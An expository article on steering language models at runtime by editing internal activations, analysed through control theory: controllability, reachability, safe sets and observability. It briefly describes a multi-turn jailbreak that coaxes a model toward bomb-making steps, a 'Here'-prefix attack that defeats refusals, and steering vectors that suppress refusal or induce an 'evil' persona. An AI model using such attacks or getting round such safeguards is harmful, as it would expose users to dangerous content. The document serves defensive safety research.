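# Runtime control of language model behaviour by intervening on internal states

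## What it means to control a model through its internal state

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment; a program picks one, appends it and repeats. The output depends on the passage and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. As the model runs, each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers for each position in the text. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states. To control the model through its internal state, a controller reads some of these vectors at runtime, compares them with a standard of acceptable behaviour, and changes them before the program picks the next fragment. Changing activations without changing the weights is called steering.

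Steering acts after a model has been trained but before it produces the text. Two better-known methods, fine-tuning and output filtering, act before and after that point respectively. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples or preference ratings, which changes its weights. Output filtering separately checks the generated text and blocks or replaces whatever fails. Because steering acts on a running model, it resembles the control of aircraft and chemical plants, where engineers keep a running system within limits by measuring and correcting it. Control theory gives precise conditions under which such a loop can succeed, and researchers have begun to ask how far language models meet them.

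### From prompt to token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how they process a prompt. The model receives the prompt as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding turns each token into a vector. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with two components. Attention moves information from earlier token positions into the current one. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately.

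Neither component replaces the vector. Each reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back, so that the vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have contributed. This running sum is the residual stream. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, break the work of layer $k$ on an activation $z_k$ into two additions:

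$$\phi_k(z_k) = z_k + a_k + m_k.$$

Here $a_k$ is the output of attention, which reads a rescaled copy of $z_k$, and $m_k$ is the output of the MLP, which reads a rescaled copy of $z_k + a_k$. Steering is possible because each layer adds its outputs to the residual stream, and a vector from outside can be added in the same way. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer actively removes it. Later layers may also remove the added vector, since the same researchers found hints that some neurons and attention heads clear what earlier layers wrote.

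After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Sampling turns the scores into a choice. In the form that Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, use, a token $y$ with logit $s_y$ has probability

$$P(y) = \frac{\exp(s_y/T)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(s_{y'}/T)}.$$

The temperature $T$ sets how strongly sampling favours the tokens with the highest logits. If there are only two candidates, with logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73 per cent at $T = 1$ and 88 per cent at $T = 0.5$. Steering shifts the logits, so it usually makes some tokens more likely without determining which one is sampled.

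The new token joins the text and the cycle starts again. At each layer, attention derives a query, a key and a value vector from each token's activation. The match between the current token's query and an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value the current token takes in. The keys and values of past tokens do not change, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how serving systems manage this cache, distinguishes prefill, when the model processes the prompt and fills the cache, from decoding, when each new token attends to all the stored entries and adds one key and one value of its own per layer.

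Keys and values are linear functions of the activation $h$, written $k = W_K h$ and $v = W_V h$ in *InfoFlow KV* (2026). Changing $h$ before a layer computes its key and value therefore changes the information available to every later token from that position.

### Where the intervention enters

Skifstad and colleagues treat the whole model as a composition of embedding, layers and unembedding, and add one term to each layer:

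$$z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k.$$

Here $z_k$ is the activation at layer $k$ for the last token position, $\phi_k$ is everything the layer does to it, and $u_k$ is the control, a vector of the same length as $z_k$. Setting every $u_k$ to zero gives the original model. The control is open loop if someone chooses the $u_k$ in advance, and closed loop if a rule $u_k = \pi_k(z_k)$ computes them from the measured activation.

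Their controller represents a concept such as toxicity as a direction $v_k$ in activation space, measures the concept's strength as the projection $v_k^\top z_k$, and scales its push by the gap between that strength and a target. An activation already at the target receives no push, whereas a fixed steering vector would move it as far as any other. Researchers disagree about which methods count as closed-loop. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), by Nguyen and colleagues, applies the classical proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule to steering across layers, but Skifstad and colleagues object that it computes its control signals offline and so amounts to open-loop control.

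Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe the effect of $u_k$ as spreading vertically, through all the layers above, and horizontally, through the cache into later tokens. When a controller intervenes again at every token, small changes can compound until the text degrades. Instead of changing the residual stream, they add vectors to the cached keys and values once, after prefill. Those entries pass through no further layers, so the change cannot build up with depth, though later tokens still attend to them.

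### The four parts of the loop

Controlling a model through its internal state requires four parts. A sensor turns the model's activations into a reading. A safe set contains the states that a safety function scores as acceptable. An actuator changes the activations, and a control law computes that change from the reading. In a thermostat, the corresponding parts are the thermometer, the permitted temperature range, the heater and the rule for switching the heater on.

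*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) presents BRT-Align, a method that has all four in a form simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose a user asks for an abusive message to send to a colleague. The sensor feeds the layer-20 activation $z_t$ of the latest token to a small neural network. To define harm, Karnik and Bansal use an existing classifier that gives the probability $c$ that a text is offensive. They set the score $\ell = 0.5 - c$ and count any score at or below zero as failure, so a text with $c = 0.8$ scores $-0.3$ and fails.

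Scoring the present text would catch the abuse only once it was on the page. The small network therefore estimates a value function,

$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \in [t,\,T]} \ell(z_\tau),$$

which is the worst score that the reply will reach between now and its end at step $T$ if nobody intervenes. The controller treats states with $V$ above a threshold $\alpha$ as safe. Its actuator adds a vector $u_t$ of limited length to the activation.

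The control law sets $u_t$ to zero while $V(z_t)$ is above $\alpha$. Otherwise, the controller samples vectors $\epsilon$ of length at most $R$ and sets $u_t$ to the one with the highest $V(z_t + \epsilon)$.

In this example, $\alpha = 0.1$ and the readings are invented. After the prompt, $V$ is 0.3 and the controller does nothing. The model begins with a few compliant but inoffensive words, and $V$ drops to $-0.2$ because replies that begin this way tend to become offensive. The search finds a vector that raises the estimate to 0.15, and the actuator adds it to the activation. Generation continues from the altered activation, perhaps towards a firm but civil message. At the next token, the sensor reads $V$ again, and if it is still above 0.1, the controller does nothing.

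A value of $-0.2$ in this scheme means that the model will fail if left alone, though some intervention might still prevent the failure. The states from which some allowed control can keep the system safe indefinitely form a different set, called the controlled invariant set. The safety function is a more pressing limitation, because the control loop can at best keep the model inside the set that its designer has defined. Karnik and Bansal's classifier learned to recognise offensive language from about 58 million tweets, so it could well score a courteous answer containing instructions for a weapon as safe.

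### Layers, tokens and turns

A dynamical system has a state and a rule that updates it. Most work that combines control theory with language models treats the updates as discrete steps, as *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) notes, but a step can be a layer, a token or a turn of conversation, depending on the paper. A result proved for one kind of step need not hold for another.

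On the layer clock, the state is the activation $z_k$ and a run takes one step per layer. The steps are deterministic because sampling happens only after the last layer. Each layer has its own weights, so the update rule changes from step to step. Skifstad and colleagues use this clock for planning. Their controller computes its response over the layers of a single pass, without accounting for later tokens, and starts again at the next token.

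When each time step produces one token, sampling makes the system random, and the state is far larger than the activation at one layer. Karnik and Bansal write the update as $(h_t, o_{t+1}) = f_{\text{LM}}(h_t, y_t)$, where $y_t$ is the new token, $o_{t+1}$ is the next output and $h_t$ contains the stored keys and values from every layer and every position so far. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) and *DNAlign* (2026) also include these keys and values in the state. In a model with 32 layers whose keys and values have 4,096 entries each, a context of 1,000 tokens produces about 262 million stored numbers, compared with 4,096 in the activation at one layer for one token.

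Because this state keeps growing, Karnik and Bansal replace it with the single activation $z_t$ and assume that the model always picks the most likely token. They acknowledge that this loses information, calling the result a partially observable abstraction. The substitution is reasonable because $z_t$ already includes whatever attention in the lower layers drew from earlier tokens. But the cache also holds information that is not used at the current token and will be used at a later one. For example, if an instruction near the top of a prompt says to change tone after the third paragraph, the activations in the second paragraph may contain little trace of it.

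Soatto and colleagues instead define the state as the window of recent text. For an unsteered model with a fixed context, the two definitions are nearly equivalent, because the same tokens always produce the same keys and values. Steering breaks this equivalence because the cache retains keys and values computed from the altered activations, so two conversations with identical text can be in different states.

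A controller can also keep its own memory across tokens. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) fixes the steering vector and its strength, and uses feedback only to decide which tokens to steer. Its controller keeps a running average of how far recent tokens have fallen short of a target, so sustained drift leads to more steering than one stray token does. PID steering instead accumulates error across layers. The two methods could be combined, with the first selecting the tokens and PID steering setting the strength.

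When steps are counted in turns, each step is a user's message together with the reply. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) describes an attack that spans several turns. A user who claims to work for a fireworks maker asks how to produce fireworks and bombs, and the model refuses. The user then asks about working in such a company, about the production process, and about how a bomb differs. Finally, the user asks for both processes side by side, and the model supplies them. Each message follows naturally from the last, so a check that looks at one message at a time has little to detect.

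Hu and colleagues model the conversation as $x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k)$, where $k$ now counts turns. The symbols resemble those of the layer equation, but the input $u_k$ is a numerical encoding of the user's message. A possible attacker chooses this input, and safety has to hold for every message that could plausibly come next. Separate networks learn the state $x_k$ from the text of the exchange, not from the language model's activations, and the defence filters dangerous queries before the model receives them. The method resembles steering, but it controls the dialogue and uses a different sensor and actuator.

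### From activation editing to control theory

Steering began as a practical technique. Subramani, Suresh and Peters worked with steering vectors in 2022, and in 2023 Turner and colleagues introduced *activation addition*, which subtracts the activations for a word such as "Hate" from those for "Love" and adds the difference while the model runs. In 2025, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, surveyed more than 130 papers on this and related techniques, most of them from the preceding year. Work based on control theory began separately. Soatto and colleagues formally defined controllability for language models in May 2023, but the inputs they studied were prompts. Kong and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2024 by training a value function on hidden states and using its gradients to change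 those states. Reachability analysis and PID control followed in 2025. In 2026, Skifstad and colleagues introduced an optimal controller, and *BarrierSteer* turned safety classifiers on hidden states into control barrier functions, which are a standard way to keep robots out of forbidden regions. *When control meets large language models*, by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), found that most methods for controlling generated text still relied on heuristics without formal guarantees. Existing proofs tend to concern a simplified model. The stability theorem that Eshraghi and colleagues published in November 2026 assumes that the text responds linearly to steering, and they present it as a certificate only for that approximation.

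## Controllability: which internal states and outputs an intervention can reach

A controller can keep a model within a safe set only if its interventions can move the state in the directions needed to stay there. In control theory, a system is controllable if, for every relevant starting state and every target in a chosen set, some allowed sequence of inputs takes the system from that start to that target. The reachable set is the set of states that inputs can produce from one particular start. A single matrix calculation is enough to determine whether a linear system is controllable. Nonlinear systems, including transformers, need a more elaborate theory, and its best-known test establishes a weaker property than controllability.

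### The rank test for linear systems

A linear system obeys

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu,$$

where $x$ is a state with $n$ entries, $\dot{x}$ is its rate of change and $u$ is the input. The matrix $A$ describes how the system moves by itself, and $B$ describes how the input enters. Around 1960 Rudolf Kalman showed that such a system is controllable exactly when the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} B & AB & A^2B & \cdots & A^{n-1}B \end{bmatrix}$$

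has rank $n$, which means that its columns include $n$ independent directions. The columns of $B$ are the directions in which the input pushes the state directly. Those of $AB$ are the directions in which the system's own motion then carries the push, and each later block repeats the step.

A cart on a rail has position $x_1$, velocity $x_2$ and a motor that sets its acceleration $u$, so $\dot{x}_1 = x_2$ and $\dot{x}_2 = u$. Here $B = (0, 1)$ and $AB = (1, 0)$, so the matrix $[B \; AB]$ has rank 2. The motor never acts on the position directly, but it can bring the cart to any position at any velocity.

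Kalman's test assumes inputs of unlimited size. The system $\dot{x} = x + u$ passes it, yet if $|u| \le 1$ and the state starts at 2, $x$ grows at a rate of at least 1 whatever the controller does. A finer measure is the controllability Gramian, which Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, give as

$$W_c = \int_{t_0}^{t_f} e^{A(t_0-\tau)} B B^\top e^{A^\top (t_0-\tau)}\, d\tau.$$

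The system is controllable when $W_c$ is invertible, and the eigenvalues of $W_c$ determine how much input energy steering requires in each direction. If one eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than another, a move of the same size in its direction takes 100 times the energy, or an input ten times as large. If the controller's input energy is limited, some directions may be out of reach in practice even though $W_c$ has full rank.

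### Lie brackets and drift

Nonlinear control theory mostly studies systems of the form

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \sum_i g_i(x)\, u_i.$$

The term $f$ is the drift, the motion that takes place when every input is zero. Each $g_i$ is a direction in which one input pushes, and it may change from state to state. The counterpart of $AB$ is the Lie bracket,

$$[f, g](x) = Dg(x)\, f(x) - Df(x)\, g(x),$$

where $D$ denotes the matrix of partial derivatives. If $f(x) = Ax$ and $g$ is a constant vector $b$, the bracket is $-Ab$, and bracketing with $f$ again gives $A^2b$, so repeated brackets reproduce Kalman's columns up to sign.

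Sussmann and Jurdjevic (1972), in *Controllability of Nonlinear Systems*, explain the bracket geometrically. If the state follows one vector field forward for a short time, then a second one, then the first backward and the second backward, it ends up slightly away from its starting point, in the direction of the bracket. Similarly, a car cannot roll sideways, but a driver who is parking can shift it slightly sideways by driving, turning, reversing and turning back.

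The Lie algebra rank condition holds at a state $x$ if $f$, the $g_i$ and all their repeated brackets together span all $n$ directions at $x$. For systems without drift, Rashevskii in 1938 and Chow in 1939 independently proved that if the condition holds throughout a connected space and every input can take both signs, the inputs can steer the system from any state to any other.

Drift changes the result because a controller can reverse its own inputs but cannot run $f$ backward. Sussmann and Jurdjevic assume that trajectories exist for all time and that the vector fields are analytic, meaning that each equals its Taylor series near every point. They show that the rank condition then holds at $x$ exactly when the reachable set from $x$ contains a small ball of full dimension. This property, called accessibility, is weaker than controllability because the ball may lie entirely to one side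 of $x$, and the system may be unable to return to $x$. Sussmann and Jurdjevic also give a stricter condition for the states reachable at exactly time $T$, a case that more closely resembles a network with a fixed number of layers.

Krener and Lobry proved similar theorems at about the same time, according to a profile of Krener by UC Davis. Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, then extended the work of Kalman and others on linear systems to nonlinear ones, and gave a matching rank condition for observability. In their version of the controllability result, the rank condition guarantees that a chain of trajectories connects nearby states, provided that some of the trajectories may run backward in time. No general criterion for full controllability is known. Lewis (2001), in *A brief on controllability of nonlinear systems*, phrases the underlying question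 as "Where can I go from here?" and notes that it has good answers in simple cases but remains open in general.

### Safety without full controllability

A small example shows how far apart accessibility, controllability and safety can be. Let

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_2^2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = u, \qquad |u| \le 1.$$

The drift is $f = (x_2^2,\, 0)$ and the input direction is $g = (0,\, 1)$. Their Lie brackets are $[f, g] = (-2x_2,\, 0)$ and $[g, [f, g]] = (-2,\, 0)$. The rank condition holds at every state because $g$ and $[g, [f, g]]$ are linearly independent. However, $x_1$ can never decrease, because its rate of change, $x_2^2$, is never negative.

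From the origin, $x_2$ changes at a rate of at most 1, so by the time it reaches a given value, $x_1$ has grown by at least $\int_0^{|x_2|} s^2\, ds = |x_2|^3/3$. The reachable set is therefore the region $x_1 \ge |x_2|^3/3$. It has an interior, as Sussmann and Jurdjevic's theorem guarantees, but the origin lies on its edge. The only bracket that points along $x_1$ when $x_2 = 0$ contains $g$ twice. Its effect depends on the square of the input, so reversing the input does not reverse the motion. Sussmann later proved a general sufficient condition for local controllability, which requires other brackets to offset such one-way terms.

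Now suppose that a state is safe if $x_1 \le 1$. Because $x_1$ rises whenever $x_2$ is not zero, the controller has to bring $x_2$ to zero before $x_1$ passes 1. The best it can do is to push $x_2$ towards zero at full strength, and $x_1$ grows by $|x_2|^3/3$ on the way. The controller can then set $u = 0$ and rest there for good. It can thus keep the system safe from exactly those states where

$$x_1 + \frac{|x_2|^3}{3} \le 1.$$

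These states form the controlled invariant set. At $(0.90,\, 0.5)$ the left-hand side is about 0.942, and the controller can keep the system safe. At $(0.97,\, 0.5)$ it is about 1.012. That state is still safe, but $x_1$ passes 1 after about 0.17 units of time even under full braking.

The cart, by contrast, is fully controllable with $|u| \le 1$, since the motor can bring it to any position and velocity given enough time. But if it starts from position 0.90 with velocity 0.5, it needs a distance of $0.5^2/2 = 0.125$ to stop, so it overshoots to 1.025 before it can return. Safety depends on whether the state lies in the controlled invariant set, and full controllability is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. Barrier functions, covered in a later section, are one way to keep the state inside such a set.

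Text generation, like $x_1$, moves in only one direction. Once a chatbot has shown a user the steps of a dangerous procedure, no later intervention can withdraw them. A runtime controller does not need to reach every state, but it must act while a safe reply is still possible.

### What carries over to transformers

The layer equation $z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k$ from the previous section gives the controller one input for every entry of the activation at every layer. If $u_k$ is unrestricted, reaching a target $z^*$ takes one step, with

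$$u_k = z^* - \phi_k(z_k).$$

The activations are trivially controllable, as they would be in a network with random weights. The harder questions are what a controller can reach with interventions of limited length, at few layers or along few directions, and whether the text then changes as intended.

The classical theorems help only partly with this, because they concern continuous time and transformer layers are discrete steps. Albertini and Sontag studied when a discrete-time counterpart of Chow's condition, that a group of forward and backward moves connects all states, implies accessibility. They call this a basic open question and prove the implication for analytic systems in several cases, including compact state spaces and, in a generic sense, typical systems.

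For small interventions, a linear approximation shows what limited effort can achieve. Let $J_k$ be the matrix of partial derivatives of $\phi_k$ along the unsteered run through $L$ layers. The change in the final activation is then approximately

$$\delta z_L \approx \sum_k \Phi_k u_k, \qquad \Phi_k = J_{L-1} \cdots J_{k+1},$$

and $W = \sum_k \Phi_k \Phi_k^\top$ plays the part of the Gramian. If later layers shrink a push in some direction to a tenth of its size, the controller has to push ten times as hard, at which point the approximation may no longer hold. The matrices $J_k$ also depend on the prompt, so an intervention that is cheap in one conversation may be expensive in another.

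Restricting the directions has a more drastic effect. Suppose a model has 32 layers and activations with 4,096 entries, and the controller can only choose how strongly to add one fixed steering vector at each layer. It then sets 32 numbers for each token, so the final activations it can produce for that token lie on a surface of at most 32 dimensions. Such a surface has no interior in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so even accessibility fails. This need not matter for safety. If the safe set depends on one score, such as a toxicity classifier's output, the controller only has to change that score, and one well-chosen direction may be enough.

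Many next-token distributions are out of reach for any intervention on activations, even one that completely controls the final activation. If that activation has 4,096 dimensions and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the unembedding step can produce only logits that lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions within the 100,000-dimensional logit space.

Kalman's test applies more directly to state-space models, an alternative to transformers that carries information forward through the recurrence $h_k = \bar{A} h_{k-1} + \bar{B} x_k$. Zakwan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory*, prove that one layer of this type is locally controllable if its linear core passes Kalman's test and the nonlinear map that feeds inputs into the core neither collapses nor stretches distances without limit. Their demonstration controls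 a simulated DC motor, not a language model. In Mamba, the best-known language model of this family, the matrices change with the input, so the fixed-matrix test cannot establish whether the model is controllable. Mabrok and Zafari instead score how strongly each input token affects all later states and outputs. In three Mamba models, they found that recent tokens had the most influence and that influence was concentrated in the middle and late layers.

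For transformers, Alcalde, Ji and Zuazua (2026), in *Reachability and Asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer Dynamics*, prove exact reachability in a simplified model. They treat depth as continuous time and the tokens as a cloud of infinitely many points, and they replace the nonlinear feed-forward step with a linear map plus a constant. If the cloud starts out Gaussian it remains Gaussian, so its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ describe it completely:

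$$\dot{\mu} = (K + V)\mu + b, \qquad \dot{\Sigma} = K\Sigma + \Sigma K^\top,$$

where $K = A + V\Sigma B$. The parameters $A$ and $b$ belong to the feed-forward step, and $B$ and $V$ to attention. If all four can vary with depth, the system can reach any target mean, together with any target covariance of the same rank as the initial one, in any positive time. The proof chooses $A$ to cancel the other terms in the first equation. What remains is $\dot{\mu} = b$, so a constant $b$ carries the mean to its target in a straight line, while $V$ reshapes the covariance. The restriction on rank is unavoidable. If the cloud starts out flat, lying within a plane in three-dimensional space, the weights can tilt and stretch it but cannot make it fill all three dimensions.

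The controls in this theorem are the model's weights, so it describes what training could produce. A runtime controller cannot change the weights, but the equations still apply to steering. Adding the same vector to every token at every depth is equivalent to changing $b$ alone. This can move the mean anywhere, but neither $b$ nor $\mu$ appears in the equation for $\Sigma$, so in this model uniform steering shifts all tokens together and cannot change how they differ from one another. The nonlinear feed-forward steps in real transformers break this separation between mean and covariance. In experiments by Alcalde and colleagues, when pretrained transformers received Gaussian inputs, the token distribution stayed close to Gaussian through the early and intermediate layers.

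### Prompts and activations reach different states

Chatbot users supply text but have no access to the model's activations. Soatto and colleagues asked whether users can still drive the model to any meaningful state. They define a meaning as a class of sentences that a trained scoring function treats as equivalent, and they count a sentence as meaningful if someone could have assembled it from pieces of text on the internet. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model produce it almost certainly in a finite number of steps.

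Their theorems concern the last few tokens of a context to which the user and the model contribute in turn. Controlling those tokens requires the model's output map to be surjective, meaning that with the most recent tokens held fixed, each possible output must result from some choice of the earlier ones. They prove that a much stronger condition is sufficient, namely that with all other tokens held fixed, the values of one particular token correspond one to one with the possible outputs. Ordinary models violate this condition at the level of tokens, because changing one incidental word in a question about the capital of France leaves the answer unchanged.

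Soatto and colleagues therefore rely on a postulate about meanings. They argue that if all prompts that lead to the same answer count as equivalent, the map from meanings to meanings is effectively one to one. They also assume that the model responds to every token the user writes. They call the postulate "the most fragile element" of their analysis, and they considered the experiments needed to test it too large to be feasible. The argument makes it plausible that a determined user can steer a chatbot to almost any meaning, but it doesn't prove this for any actual model.

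They also consider what the designer can do in return. If $u_k$ is the user's input at turn $k$, $v_k$ an input that the designer controls and $n_k$ the randomness of sampling, the conversation evolves as

$$x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k, v_k) + n_k.$$

The designer looks for a $v$ that delays the first toxic state for as long as possible while changing harmless replies as little as possible. Soatto and colleagues expect this problem to be intractable for current models without simplifications such as linear dynamics. Controlled invariance is harder to achieve when the user is an adversary, because the designer needs a suitable response to every message the user might send.

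Steering also produces internal states that almost surely no prompt can produce, as Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model with a limited context accepts only finitely many prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. To match a prompt, a steered activation would have to land exactly on one of those points. The proof treats the squared distance between a steered activation and the natural activation of some other prompt as a function of the model's weights. With smooth components such as the GELU activation function, this distance is an analytic function. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability zero, so the proof needs only one choice of weights for which the two activations differ.

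The result holds for models that start from randomly initialised weights and are trained for any finite number of steps. It covers the usual kind of steering vector, the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts. An adversary could construct a vector that forces a match at one token position, but the activations would almost surely diverge at the next.

The theorem concerns only exact matches, so a difference of one part in a billion would satisfy it. Mishra and colleagues leave open whether some prompt comes close to a steered state. Their proof also does not cover models whose numbers have been rounded to low precision, though a test on a 4-bit model gave similar results. The practical claim therefore rests on their experiments with three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. They used vectors that suppress refusal or induce an "evil" persona, with ten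 prompts for each. An inversion algorithm recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations every time, but failed at the first token on steered activations. When they forced the algorithm to choose the nearest token at each position, it mostly returned the original prompt, which produced the unsteered behaviour.

They also tried to imitate refusal steering by placing up to 64 examples of harmful answers before the request. Adding examples made the attack succeed more often but moved the activations further from the steered ones. A much simpler attack, which made the reply begin with the word "Here", raised the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 3.8 to 92.8 per cent, compared with 99.0 per cent for steering. A version of the same model trained to resist perturbations of its activations resisted the "Here" attack completely, but steering still succeeded in 91.0 per cent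 of cases. Similar behaviour can thus arise from different internal states, and success with steering is poor evidence that a prompt could do the same. Being able to reach more states is useful to a controller, but steering can take the model into states on which nobody trained or tested the controller's sensor.

### Estimating controllability by sampling

None of these theorems can certify that a particular model is controllable in a particular task. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate this from samples, treating the model as a black box. An initial text $x_0$ and a sequence of inputs $u_0, \dots, u_{t-1}$ lead to an output $x_t$, and a function $h$ assigns it a measured value $y_t = h(x_t)$, such as its length or formality. The reachable set is

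$$\mathcal{R}(x_0, \mathcal{U}, t) = \{\tilde{y} : y_t = \tilde{y} \text{ for some } u_0, \dots, u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U}\}.$$

A model is controllable on a set of values if there is a time $t$ at which it can reach every value in the set from any initial text. Since text is discrete, a model may never reach a value such as 0.333 exactly. For continuous measurements, Cheng and colleagues therefore allow an error $\gamma$ and divide the range into $N$ bins.

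To estimate the reachable set from one initial text, they draw inputs at random and record which outcomes occur. Suppose a bin has probability at least $p$ under these random inputs. All $m$ samples miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing any of up to $N$ such bins is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ leads to their first bound:

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\; \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

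For two outcomes, such as safe and unsafe, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.01$, the second term is $\log(0.025)/\log(0.99) \approx 367.04$, so 368 samples suffice. With ten bins, 528 samples suffice. The bound requires no knowledge of the model's size or architecture, but measuring several attributes at once multiplies the number of bins. Ten attributes with ten bins each could require ten billion bins, unless the attributes are closely related. For complex outputs, Cheng and colleagues recommend a coarse division such as safe and unsafe.

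Controllability also has to hold across initial texts. Their $\alpha$-controllable set contains the bins that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of initial texts can reach. They estimate it by sampling $k$ initial texts, estimating the reachable set of each and keeping the bins common to all of them. A bin that too few initial texts can reach is unlikely to survive many such intersections. The second bound is

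$$k \ge \frac{\log(\varepsilon\, \delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the total weight of the bins wrongly kept and $\delta_C$ is the permitted chance of exceeding that limit. The overall confidence is $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$, where $\delta_R$ is the error probability $\delta$ allowed for each reachable set.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = \delta_C = 0.05$, the bound requires 57 initial texts. If each reachable set also had an error probability of 0.05, the overall confidence would be only about 5 per cent. Raising it to 90 per cent requires a $\delta_R$ of about 0.0009. For two outcomes and $p = 0.01$, that means 767 samples per initial text, or 43,719 conversations in all, which is practical for a small model but takes a lot of compute for a large one.

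In their main language experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B to write a story with a requested formality between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scored the result. For up to five turns, the model then received automatic feedback on whether its text was too formal or too informal, along with the requested and measured scores. Without examples in the prompt, no model became fully controllable within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the full range by the fifth turn ($\alpha = 0.1$, overall error probability 0.05), but SmolLM3-3B still could not.

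A model can reach the full range of outputs and still miss the requested value. Qwen3-4B followed requests most closely, with a median error of 0.09, but the models often overshot the target instead of settling on it, even though the feedback stated the size of the error. In a separate test of Qwen models without examples, larger models covered more of the range, yet the 14-billion-parameter version missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for choosing at random.

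Results on one task did not predict results on another, as the five-example experiments with greedy decoding show:

| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Not fully controllable | Full range | Full range |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% of range | 7% of range | 61% of range |
| Even or odd number | Not fully controllable | Both outcomes | Not fully controllable |

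SmolLM3-3B usually produced an even or odd number as requested, but it was not reliable enough from some initial texts. Average accuracy can therefore hide a failure of controllability, which requires reliable control from nearly all starting points.

The guarantees apply only to the chosen distributions of inputs and initial texts, the chosen measurement and the system tested. If 368 random conversations produce no unsafe reply, the first bound supports the conclusion that such replies have a probability below 1 per cent under the sampled distributions. The restriction to chosen distributions matters most for harmful outcomes, because an attacker searches for rare inputs instead of drawing them at random. The definition also uses only the value at time $t$, so a conversation can count as reaching a safe outcome at turn five even if it passed through an unsafe one at turn three. Testing for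 controlled invariance would require scoring every turn and choosing each input based on the conversation so far.

The framework of Cheng and colleagues allows activation steering as an input, but all their experiments use prompts. To apply the framework to a runtime controller, a tester would sample the strength or direction of the intervention and record whether each reply is safe. The estimate would hold only for that controller's limits on length, layers and directions, so the tester would have to repeat the sampling whenever those limits changed.

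## Observability: what activations reveal about coming behaviour

A runtime controller acts on its sensor's readings, so the sensor has to distinguish conversations that are heading for harm from those that are not, while there is still time to change the outcome. Control theory studies a related problem called observability, which is whether measurements are enough to tell a system's internal states apart. The theory explains why some dispositions stay hidden until a particular input arrives. It helps less with the usual problem for developers, who can already read every activation and need to predict what the model will do next.

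### Indistinguishable states and the rank condition

Let a system have a state $x$ with $n$ entries, an input $u$ and a measurement $y$:

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u), \qquad y = g(x).$$

Hermann and Krener call two states indistinguishable if every admissible input produces the same measurements from both. A system is observable if no two different states are indistinguishable.

Their test uses the measurement and its rates of change. If $\varphi$ is a function of the state, its Lie derivative under a constant input $u$ is

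$$L_u \varphi(x) = \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial x}\, f(x, u),$$

the rate at which $\varphi$ changes as the system moves. The test starts with the entries of $g$, adds their Lie derivatives under every constant input, then the Lie derivatives of those, and so on. The input may differ from one derivative to the next. Each function in this collection has a differential, which is the row vector of its $n$ partial derivatives. The observability rank condition holds at $x$ if the differentials at $x$ span all $n$ dimensions.

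An observer could work out the value of every function in the collection by switching between constant inputs and recording how $y$ responds, so indistinguishable states must agree on all the functions. But if $n$ of the functions have independent differentials at $x$, no two states close to $x$ can agree on all of them. The rank condition therefore guarantees that some input distinguishes $x$ from any given state nearby. Hermann and Krener also prove a near-converse. If inputs can always distinguish neighbouring states in this way without moving the system far, the condition can fail only on a set of states with no interior.

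For a linear system with $y = Cx$, the differentials are the rows of $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$, and the test is a rank calculation like Kalman's. For the cart in the previous section, a position sensor gives $C = (1, 0)$ and $CA = (0, 1)$. The rank is 2, so the changes in position determine the velocity. A speedometer alone gives $C = (0, 1)$ and $CA = (0, 0)$, which leaves the position unknown.

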